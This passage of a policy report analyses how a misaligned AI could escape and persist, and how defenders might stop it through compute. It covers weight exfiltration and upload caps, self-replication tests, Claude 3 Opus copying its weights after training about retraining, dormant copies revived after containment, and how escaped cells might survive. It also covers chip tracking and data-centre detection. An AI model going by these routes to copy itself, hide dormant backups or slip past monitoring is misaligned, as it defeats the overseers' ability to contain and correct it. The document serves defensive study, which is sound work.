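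The same analysis describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The run uses ordinary data parallelism, and the sites exchange gradients at every step. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and each step takes nearly five seconds, so the delay from distance is minor. The links would need a very high bandwidth of 6 petabits per second, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them. Separate sites require more permits and engineering and add points of failure, and a future training method might need faster links than the sites have.

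Google's version of DiLoCo would need much less bandwidth between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports a simulation with eight data centres that needs 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for conventional training. The actual training run, of a 12-billion-parameter model, used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions.

The sites also no longer wait for one another, which matters more to someone trying to stop a run. Each trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its weights to a central synchroniser, which merges whatever has arrived. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight independent groups, 88% of the capacity did useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips. Switching off one of eight equal sites would therefore slow the run by about an eighth, whereas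 previously it might have halted the whole run.

Brief network cuts would probably also do little to disrupt training spread over many sites. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) reports simulations in which a 70-million-parameter language model missed a fifth of its synchronisation rounds and ended with about 2% higher error. Long outages, however, raised a tiny test model's error by 16% when each site missed between a fifth and a quarter of the rounds. Both models are far too small to establish how outages would affect a frontier training run.

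Spreading frontier training over many sites would not make it hard to see. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's analysis draws 300 megawatts. A defender would have to reach more facilities, but each would still be among the largest industrial consumers of power in its area.

### How far behind the frontier

The usual measure of training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For most language models, this is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

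| Model | Training | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | internet | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B (planned) | 11 racks | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | data centres | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B was trained with less than a hundredth of the estimated compute used for GPT-5 and about a thousandth of that used for Grok 4, both 2025 models. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 probably use several thousand times as much as Covenant-72B did.

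Training runs over the internet have been growing faster than frontier runs, at about 20-fold a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubted that they would. It thought the supply of chips would be the obstacle, since the bandwidth problem seemed solvable. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, less than a third of GPT-5's total. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could perhaps do 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI doesn't expect either kind of network to bring internet training level with the frontier this decade.

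A rich organisation could instead spread training over its own sites. Rahman models a developer with two years to train, ordinary 100-megabit connections, and no site more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about $31 million of hardware, around three times the cost of doing it in one place. Reaching GPT-5's total would take $2.3 billion. The limited memory at each site would also force the developer to train too small a model for too long, and Rahman estimates that the result would only match a well-proportioned model trained with less than a third of the compute. These figures extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so the larger ones are very uncertain. They suggest that the method is an option for a determined state or company, but a poor one for an escaped AI with a few stolen accounts.

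A modest secret cluster might be a more practical way round controls on large sites than distributed training. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Open Athena reports in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the training data is 18 trillion tokens. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 792 GPUs, for about three months. The run's total compute is more than five times Covenant-72B's. At the power per rack that Epoch AI assumes in its 10-gigawatt plan, the whole cluster would draw about 2 megawatts. Defenders who watched only sites of hundreds of megawatts would miss a cluster this size, though it would fall far short of producing a new frontier model.

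### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

An escaped model would already have its own weights and could try to improve them through reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at reasoning and at carrying out tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. The machines doing it need the current weights, but they don't need to exchange data with one another, and they send back mostly text.

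In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that produce attempts don't need the latest weights. They often use a version two to five updates old, so they can keep working while a newer one downloads. INTELLECT-2, which the company Prime Intellect ran in 2025, used this method to train a 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training. So only about a fifth of the total compute had to be on hardware suited to training.

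Spreading training over many sites would be harder for a model as large as K3, which is about ninety times the size of INTELLECT-2's model. Each inference site would need at least one full server, and downloading a complete new version of the model at 1 gigabit per second would take three and a half hours. Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-3, was larger and used a centralised cluster.

The hardware that updates the weights has to be in one place, but it doesn't have to be large. By Rahman's ratio, the 17 servers that could hold K3 during training would draw about a quarter of a megawatt. Updates on so few chips would be slow, and the model would still need enough servers elsewhere to generate its attempts at tasks. Controlling the large sites would therefore be much more effective at stopping an escaped model from training a stronger successor from scratch than at stopping it from gradually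 improving at particular tasks.

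## How a model's weights could leave the facility

An AI system is no longer localised once a usable copy of its weights is on unidentified hardware. But the copy becomes a second running system only if someone, or the AI itself, loads it onto suitable accelerators, starts it with working software and keeps it running. Keeping it running can be harder than making the copy, because rented accelerators cost money every hour and the owner of stolen ones may notice.

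A thief, a dishonest employee or a careless customer could take the weights out. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights, or gets someone else to copy them, to hardware that its developer does not control. News about AIs "escaping" often does not involve self-exfiltration. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes agents that got out of internal tests and hacked companies, which they could do without their weights being moved.

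An agent that uses a closed model through the developer's public interface has no access to the weights. To exfiltrate itself, a closed model would therefore first need access to the internal systems of its developer or of a partner that holds the weights.

### How long copying takes

The minimum time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

*time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second*

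A 1-terabyte file would take about 13 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second.

| File | Size | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| Round example | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized open model | 119 GB | 95 seconds | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
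| Adapter, a small file of changes to a model | 0.2 GB | 0.2 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 16 seconds |

Real transfers are slower, because other traffic shares the connection and the receiving end may not keep up. Even so, a fast connection leaves people little time to react. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file could leave in less than half the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its responders to check an alert. At 100 megabits per second, only about 2% of the file would leave in that time.

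### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can gain time by limiting how much data leaves the building, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). The weights of a leading model are very large, whereas most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small enough to leak through any gap in security. If simple, separate equipment on the outgoing cable enforces a cap, an attacker who controls every computer inside still cannot send more than the cap allows.

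A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount of text the model has to send customers, because their answers leave by the same route as stolen weights would. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. A cap at that level would let the full weights out in about a day.

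That is the worst case, in which the thief uses the whole allowance. As a reader of the post objected, someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only a part of the allowance:

*days to copy out = size of the weights ÷ (daily cap × share of the cap the thief can use)*

If the weights take up 1 terabyte, outgoing traffic is capped at 1 terabyte a day, and a thief can use 5% of that cap, the theft takes 20 days. Nobody has published a good estimate of the share a thief could use. It depends on how much spare room the cap leaves for busy periods and on how closely people watch the traffic.

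Greenblatt mainly proposes compressing the text so that the developer can lower the cap. The developer keeps copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts each token of the strong model's answer, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token to which the weaker model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂(*p*) bits to send. At a probability of 90%, that is 0.15 bits, compared with 16 or more for sending the token as ordinary text. A thief can't compress the weights in the same way, because they look much more like random numbers than text does.

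Rinberg and colleagues measured how far text shrinks. Applied to their example of a terabyte of text a day and a terabyte of weights, the ratios give these delays:

| Method | Text left after compression | Minimum time to copy out 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| Prediction by a small general model | 18% | 6 days |
| The same, with adapters for particular subjects | 9% | 11 days |
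| Asking the model for a terser answer first | about 3% | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 8 months to 4.6 years |

The 3% figure comes from maths and coding problems, so it may not hold for ordinary conversation. In the last method, a small model outside the facility drafts an answer and puts ten yes-or-no questions to the large model inside, which replies with ten bits. This closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues do not consider it ready for use. Compression that a company could deploy today would increase the time needed to copy out the weights from a day to a week or two. These figures are for text, and a company that also delivers images or video from the same servers would need a much higher cap on outgoing data.

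Redwood Research's post raised the possibility that a cap on uploads could rule out theft over the network altogether, if a model's total lifetime output were smaller than its weights. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that this could be done at low cost, and about 60% that upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence. On the newer figures, the text OpenAI's models produce in a year is about 365 times the size of one frontier model. Some of that text comes from smaller models, and compression would cut the ratio, but a cap now looks more like a way to delay theft than to rule it out.

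### Why the limits fail for small models

How easily a model's weights can be protected depends on their size relative to its daily output. A very large model with few users is the easiest to protect, while a small model with many users is the hardest, because its developer has to let out so much text that the weights would be hard to notice among it. Under a cap of 1 terabyte a day, the 119-gigabyte Qwen model could leave in under three hours. Greenblatt expected this problem with cheap, heavily used models, which developers build to produce far more tokens than they have parameters.

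Adapters are even harder to contain. Many organisations take a public model and train a small adapter to change its behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues consider a team of about twenty people whose use of such a model sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day. A private adapter of 10 to 200 megabytes could leave in between 20 minutes and 8 hours without exceeding that rate. If a model's misaligned behaviour came from the adapter, only the adapter would have to leave, since anyone can download the rest.

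Upload limits offer no protection when a model's weights are already public. The misaligned instance may be in one building, but usable copies of the same weights are available elsewhere. Its instructions, memory files and passwords distinguish it from those copies, and they take up very little space.

### What developers do to protect the weights

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic lists limits on outgoing data among its protections for "multi-terabyte model weights". A second employee must also approve access to the weights, only approved devices can log in to the systems that contain them, and cloud settings block anyone from writing the weights to outside storage. Anthropic designed these protections to stop most non-state attackers, but does not claim that they would stop states or "sophisticated insiders", meaning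 people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

A model that works inside the company that built it is in some ways more like an insider than an outside thief. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally gets relatively sensitive internal access, and its report treats self-exfiltration as one of the main risk pathways. Anthropic argues that an attempt would begin with several highly suspicious actions, that a failed attempt would probably alert the company, and that running an outside operation undetected would be near or beyond the model's abilities. It counts the security of the weights and related monitoring as only a weak mitigating factor. It relies more on having found no sign that the model wanted to leave, and on its view that an escaped copy could do limited harm.

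Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because of how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change concerns misalignment in general rather than self-exfiltration specifically. The card also describes the two models as the strongest at cyber tasks that the company had released, which is relevant to how hard the early steps of self-exfiltration would be for them.

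### Tests of the separate steps

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by Palisade Research, distinguishes whether a model would try to replicate from whether it could. Most tests address only whether it could, since researchers tell the model to replicate and see how far it gets.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, divided the problem into 20 families of tasks in its RepliBench tests (2025). They cover how a model might obtain money and computing power, get hold of weights, install them on new machines and keep its access. AISI reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families.

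AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracks 11 of the tasks over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as buying computing power and passing a financial company's identity checks. They struggled to install themselves on the new machines and to hold on to them.

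An agent can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout. For these reasons, AISI judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, but newer models are much better at long tasks.

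### Tests of the whole sequence

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked models to carry out the whole process of replicating themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported success with two open models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested 32 models ten times each, and 11 succeeded at least once. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy of both the model and its agent software was running and answering requests. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 to 123 billion parameters.

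The title of the 2024 study overstates what the experiments showed. The models were smaller and weaker than the leading systems of the time. Pan and colleagues needed open models because a copied agent that still called OpenAI's servers would stop when OpenAI switched them off. The "target device" was a software container on the researchers' own server, and the model already had access to the container. Air and colleagues' main criticism is that the model did not have to break into the device. Installing a downloadable model on a machine that one is allowed to use is ordinary technical work that many people do every day.

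Palisade's own experiments also required the agent to break into a machine. Air and colleagues placed an agent and a set of weights on one machine, and gave the agent the name of a second machine that ran a deliberately vulnerable website. The agent had to find the weakness, obtain a login, copy the weights across and start a working model there. It received one set of instructions and no further help. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

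| Agent | Weights it copied | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 58% | 56% | 33% |

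Even the oldest Claude models had little trouble with the break-in. Claude Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred them and started the software, but the copied model didn't respond. OpenAI's models improved similarly, from no working copies with GPT-5 to a 33% success rate with GPT-5.4.

Claude and GPT ran on their developers' servers throughout these tests, and in successful runs they installed a copy of Qwen, a much smaller open model. No closed model copied itself. The experiments show that frontier models have most of the skills needed to install a model on a hacked machine, but they do not test whether a frontier model could get its own weights past the protections around them.

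The Qwen models copied themselves, and the copies could make further copies. After one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B moved through four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different weakness to break into each new one. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With only one attempt at each stage, a chain would complete all three about once in a thousand tries, although a real agent could keep trying.

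All the targets were easier than real ones. Each had a suitable accelerator, one simple weakness, no defensive software and a login stored where companies rarely leave one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have such an accelerator, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into, but they did not test this.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), outside experts also point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, adds that a system as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources. Air and colleagues address the concern about traffic in their paper, arguing that companies that own accelerators move large models around all the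 time, so one more transfer may not stand out. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make.

Few hacked machines could hold a frontier model, so the objection about resources is right about them. It is weaker for rented machines, because a single server of the latest generation can run Kimi K3, a near-frontier model.

### Whether models try

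Evidence that models would try to copy out their own weights without instructions is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy out its weights, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Pan and colleagues (2025) describe runs in which a model working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, then copied itself. In both cases, researchers had set up the situation to give the model a reason to copy itself. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by late 2025.

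Anthropic expects that if Mythos Preview did try to move its weights out of the facility, the most likely cause would be recklessness, with the model using an outside server to get around some obstacle in a long task. Such a model would probably not try to hide the attempt, so it would be much easier to stop than a model that had planned its escape.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave replication less weight in their safety policies while success rates in tests of it were rising. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stronger protections and no longer does, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release.

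### The self-exfiltration window

Gruetzemacher calls the period after a copy gets out and starts running the "self-exfiltration window". The system is capable and newly independent, but it has no backup sites and still depends on computers and connections that people can identify. He places this window in a grid that classifies hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves.

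| | Not yet established | Deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| **Very capable** | Self-exfiltration window | Rogue AI, the worst case |
| **Less capable** | Nuisance rogue | Swarm of replicating agents |

While only one copy of the model is outside the facility, cutting off its compute can still stop it completely. If that copy is on a rented server, the owner can end the escape by switching off the server, and the developer can pause the original. Once there are copies in several places under different names, each needs a separate search.

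The tests suggest that the window could be short. A terabyte takes between minutes and a day to move, and Palisade's agents made each copy in an hour or less. A large model would not keep doubling every hour, which would turn one copy into more than a thousand in ten hours, because suitable hardware would run out first. The length of the window depends mostly on how fast the system can find a second and a third place to run, which no published test has measured.

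The window may also close before defenders know it has opened. A detection time of 10 days would be far too slow. Limits on outgoing data and alarms on unusual transfers are useful because they give warning before the copy starts, while the whole system is still in the developer's building.

### Dormant copies

A search for running instances would miss a copy that is only stored. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on one or two ordinary disks and produce no network traffic while stored there.

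Gruetzemacher describes how a system could prepare to return after being contained. Before containment, it spreads its weights over many consumer devices and leaves behind a simple program that follows the news. When the news suggests that the emergency measures are over, the program restarts the model across those devices with a message the model wrote in advance. The revived system would know more than before about how people respond.

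Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the computation might be excessive and the delays very long, as they would be for K3 on a chain of home computers. The system would also have to gain access to a large number of devices well ahead of time. In the meantime, owners would replace, wipe and update their machines, and a dormant model could not respond. But a revived copy might need to run only long enough to obtain one good server.

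Simpler kinds of dormancy seem more likely, since a person can restart an old backup or a stolen copy of the weights without the model's help. Operators may even restart a contained system by default when they restore their services.

### Whether escaped copies could last

Researchers disagree about whether copies that got past the window would last. Those who think they would imagine a system that divides itself into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own hardware, income and disguise. Sellers and rental companies in many countries supply accelerators and ask few questions, and a small installation in an office building draws too little power to attract notice. Even with great resources, police forces and armies have rarely managed to eliminate every member of an insurgent group or hacker network. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that a swarm of fairly simple agents would be difficult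 to eradicate, even though each is weak, because they are everywhere, copy themselves and adapt.

Simple arithmetic supports this, if the cells really are independent. If each has a probability *s* of surviving a campaign against it, the chance that at least one of *n* cells survives is:

*1 − (1 − s)ⁿ*

With a 5% chance for each cell, ten cells give a 40% chance that something survives, and a hundred give 99.4%.

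Independence is a strong assumption, however, because the cells would run the same model, which would tend to solve the same problem in the same way. They might use the same software, the same kind of payment or the same supplier, so investigators who understood one cell could find others. Cells that cooperate also have to communicate, and investigators could follow those communications. The copies would leave more traces as they did more work.

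Sceptics also stress that law-abiding companies and governments hold most of the world's accelerators and would be improving their defences with better models than the escaped one. Accelerators are valuable enough that their owners notice when someone else is using them. Anthropic makes this point about its own chips but considers it a weak safeguard. Renting hardware openly would also be difficult, since rental companies can check identities and close accounts. Every cell would need a steady income, probably from crime, to pay for its server.

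If each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before someone removes it, the population grows until hardware runs short. If the average is below one, the copies eventually die out. Better models raise the average, and better security and faster detection lower it. At the 6% success rate of Palisade's third stage, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable machines to produce one successor. At Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, it would need to attack little more than one, but only if the targets were as weak as Palisade's.

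The two sides are partly answering different questions. It is plausible both that people could not find every copy and that the copies would never control more than a tiny share of the world's computing power. A few hidden servers could not compete with a frontier developer, and their model would fall further behind each month. The copies could still do harm, and defenders might have to keep expensive emergency measures in place because they could not be sure every copy was gone.

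## Finding the data centres and tracing the system to one of them

To stop an AI system through its compute, defenders have to know where the world's accelerators are and which of them are running the system. Finding large sites is the easier part, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But a list of buildings doesn't show who is using the servers inside, and a misaligned system could be running in a known data centre.

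### How researchers find a data centre from outside

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres, compiled mostly from public sources. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually start with a news story, company announcement or social media post that gives a rough location, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

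From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, except for its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. The chips give off so much heat that rows of fans usually cover the roof or surround the building. The generators are mostly diesel and stand in a line along the side, and the substation connects the site to the grid.

The cooling equipment also gives away roughly how much computing is inside. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so:

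*power of the computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost the same figure. The method fails if they misidentify the equipment. When they mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

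Permits provide some of the missing information. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and blueprints. Many American local governments put these documents online. Elsewhere the rules vary, and there may be no documents available before construction is visible in satellite images.

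Some sites are harder to recognise. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of accelerators. A state could also hide a site underground. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, describes seismic sensors that can detect underground activity, but it treats such specialised sensing as a way to confirm a suspicion about one place, not to search a country. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as another hiding place and notes that nobody had shown that an underwater site could be large enough to train a frontier model.

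### How much of the world's compute is in known places

In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operating site on Epoch AI's list. By November a site that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken it.

| Site | Power for computing equipment, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

For comparison, Epoch AI says the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts of electricity on average. Sites outside the United States tend to be smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

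Epoch AI estimates how much is missing from such a list by comparing the computing power at the sites it has found with its estimate of the total for all AI chips sold. In September, 86 sites accounted for about 44% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December the share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. On the central estimate, the average site in the database held about half a percent of the world total. An emergency order that reached all 86 sites would have covered nearly half of the world's AI compute, though a single site can be a campus with buildings several kilometres apart.

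The other half is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, covers the United States better than other countries, and often misses sites under 100 megawatts. The owners of the missing sites know where they are, and so do their electricity suppliers. A government that can demand records could build a much fuller list, at least for its own territory, than researchers working from satellite images.

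Even when a site is on the list, the public may not know who is using it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for instance, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud companies and often keep the terms secret, so an outsider could not use a map of data centres to find every building where a particular model runs.

### How small a cluster has to be to blend in

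A smaller cluster can be hidden among more ordinary buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and cites figures from Pilz and Heim on how many data centres are at least that big. The server counts below are upper limits and again assume that an eight-chip server draws 14.3 kilowatts.

| Power | Eight-chip servers | What else draws as much |
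|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 7,000 | Large data centres and heavy industry |
| 10 MW | 700 | 335 to 1,325 data centres, as well as paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses |
| 0.1 MW | 7 | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, as well as hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges |

The counts of data centres are probably too low, because they leave out many private and Chinese ones.

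Researchers who depend on public sources start to have trouble telling a cluster from other sites somewhere below 100 megawatts. With access to electricity records, a government's limit is probably nearer 10 megawatts. Investigators could check a list of a thousand or so sites one by one, but not within the hours or days of an emergency. Well below 10 megawatts, they can learn very little from power use alone, and a foreign government can't count on the local electricity company's help.

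These limits are much better suited to stopping frontier training than to finding an escaped copy. A frontier training run needs hundreds of megawatts, but Marin's 2-megawatt cluster would be hard to pick out, and a single server can run Kimi K3 while using less power than a supermarket.

### Registers of chips

An alternative is to follow the chips instead of looking for buildings. Only a few companies design advanced accelerators, and each chip has its own identity, so a register could in principle record where every one of them goes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call tracking essential for many ways of governing compute, because authorities have to know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that favours a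 coordinated halt to dangerous AI development. They grade five measures by how ready the technology is:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Monitor data centres continuously | High |
| Concentrate AI chips in a few declared data centres | Medium |
| Build location tracking into the hardware | Low |

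"High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that there is no working prototype. A register therefore mostly needs laws and staff. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon, because every chip that ships unrecorded makes tracking harder.

An inspector would not have to see every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the location and owner of random samples, from the factory until the chip's destruction. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of discovering that something is wrong is:

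*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1% of chips were missing, checking a sample of 300 would reveal this 95% of the time. The check takes little effort, but it doesn't show where the missing chips went. Someone would also have to trace the owners of chips sold before the register began.

Smuggling gives some idea of how much a register could miss. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were H100s in complete servers, they could hold about 14,000 copies of Kimi K3.

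Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He explains that a chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these sales can divert it. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Estimates of the rest depend on guesses about how much goes undetected, and a guess of 50% gives a very different estimate from a guess of 90%.

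Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but they are presumably in Chinese data centres whose operators know exactly what they have. The Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to. The number of chips that can't be located therefore depends on which governments share what they know.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification means technical checks on where an accelerator physically is. In the version with most support, a trusted server called a landmark sends the chip a short message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

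*maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2*

The calculation divides by two because the message travels both ways. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. The absolute limit, using the speed of light in empty space, is 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, so it is not in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China, or it could be nearby with a slow connection. Using several landmarks in different places narrows the area down, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that indirect routes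 and congestion distort the distance estimates, and describes methods that use each landmark's past measurements to find the most likely location.

A quick reply proves that a chip is near a landmark, because the chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early. A slow reply may still come from a nearby chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) concludes that enforcement needs honest landmarks close to where the chips should be.

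The owner might also cheat with a relay, a machine near the landmark that answers on the chip's behalf. To prevent this, the chip can sign each reply with a unique cryptographic key, which modern AI chips contain, so that no other machine can produce a valid answer. A relay would then have to forward every message to the real chip, and the added delay would reveal the distance. This protection lasts only until someone extracts the key, so some designs seal the chip and a secure processor in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a device would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. The same hardware might let authorities switch a chip off remotely, which would reduce their need to find it.

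*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tests a version of this method for rented chips that don't give the renter access to a key, identifying each chip by a physical fingerprint instead. Using 167 public landmarks, it placed an older Nvidia chip, a V100, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations. It located a newer B200 to within 44 kilometres. That is often precise enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the address an engineer would need to disconnect it.

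Results like these are also relevant to Barnett and colleagues' low rating for hardware tracking. Their category includes sealed, tamper-resistant devices, which have not yet been developed. Timing replies with existing chips is less ambitious, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that manufacturers could enable it by updating the chips' firmware (their built-in software).

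Estimates of the cost of verifying chip locations have become less optimistic. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In CSET's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious cases and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of timed signals.

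### The Chip Security Act

As of 9 December 2026, no American law required location verification, but the proposed Chip Security Act would. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

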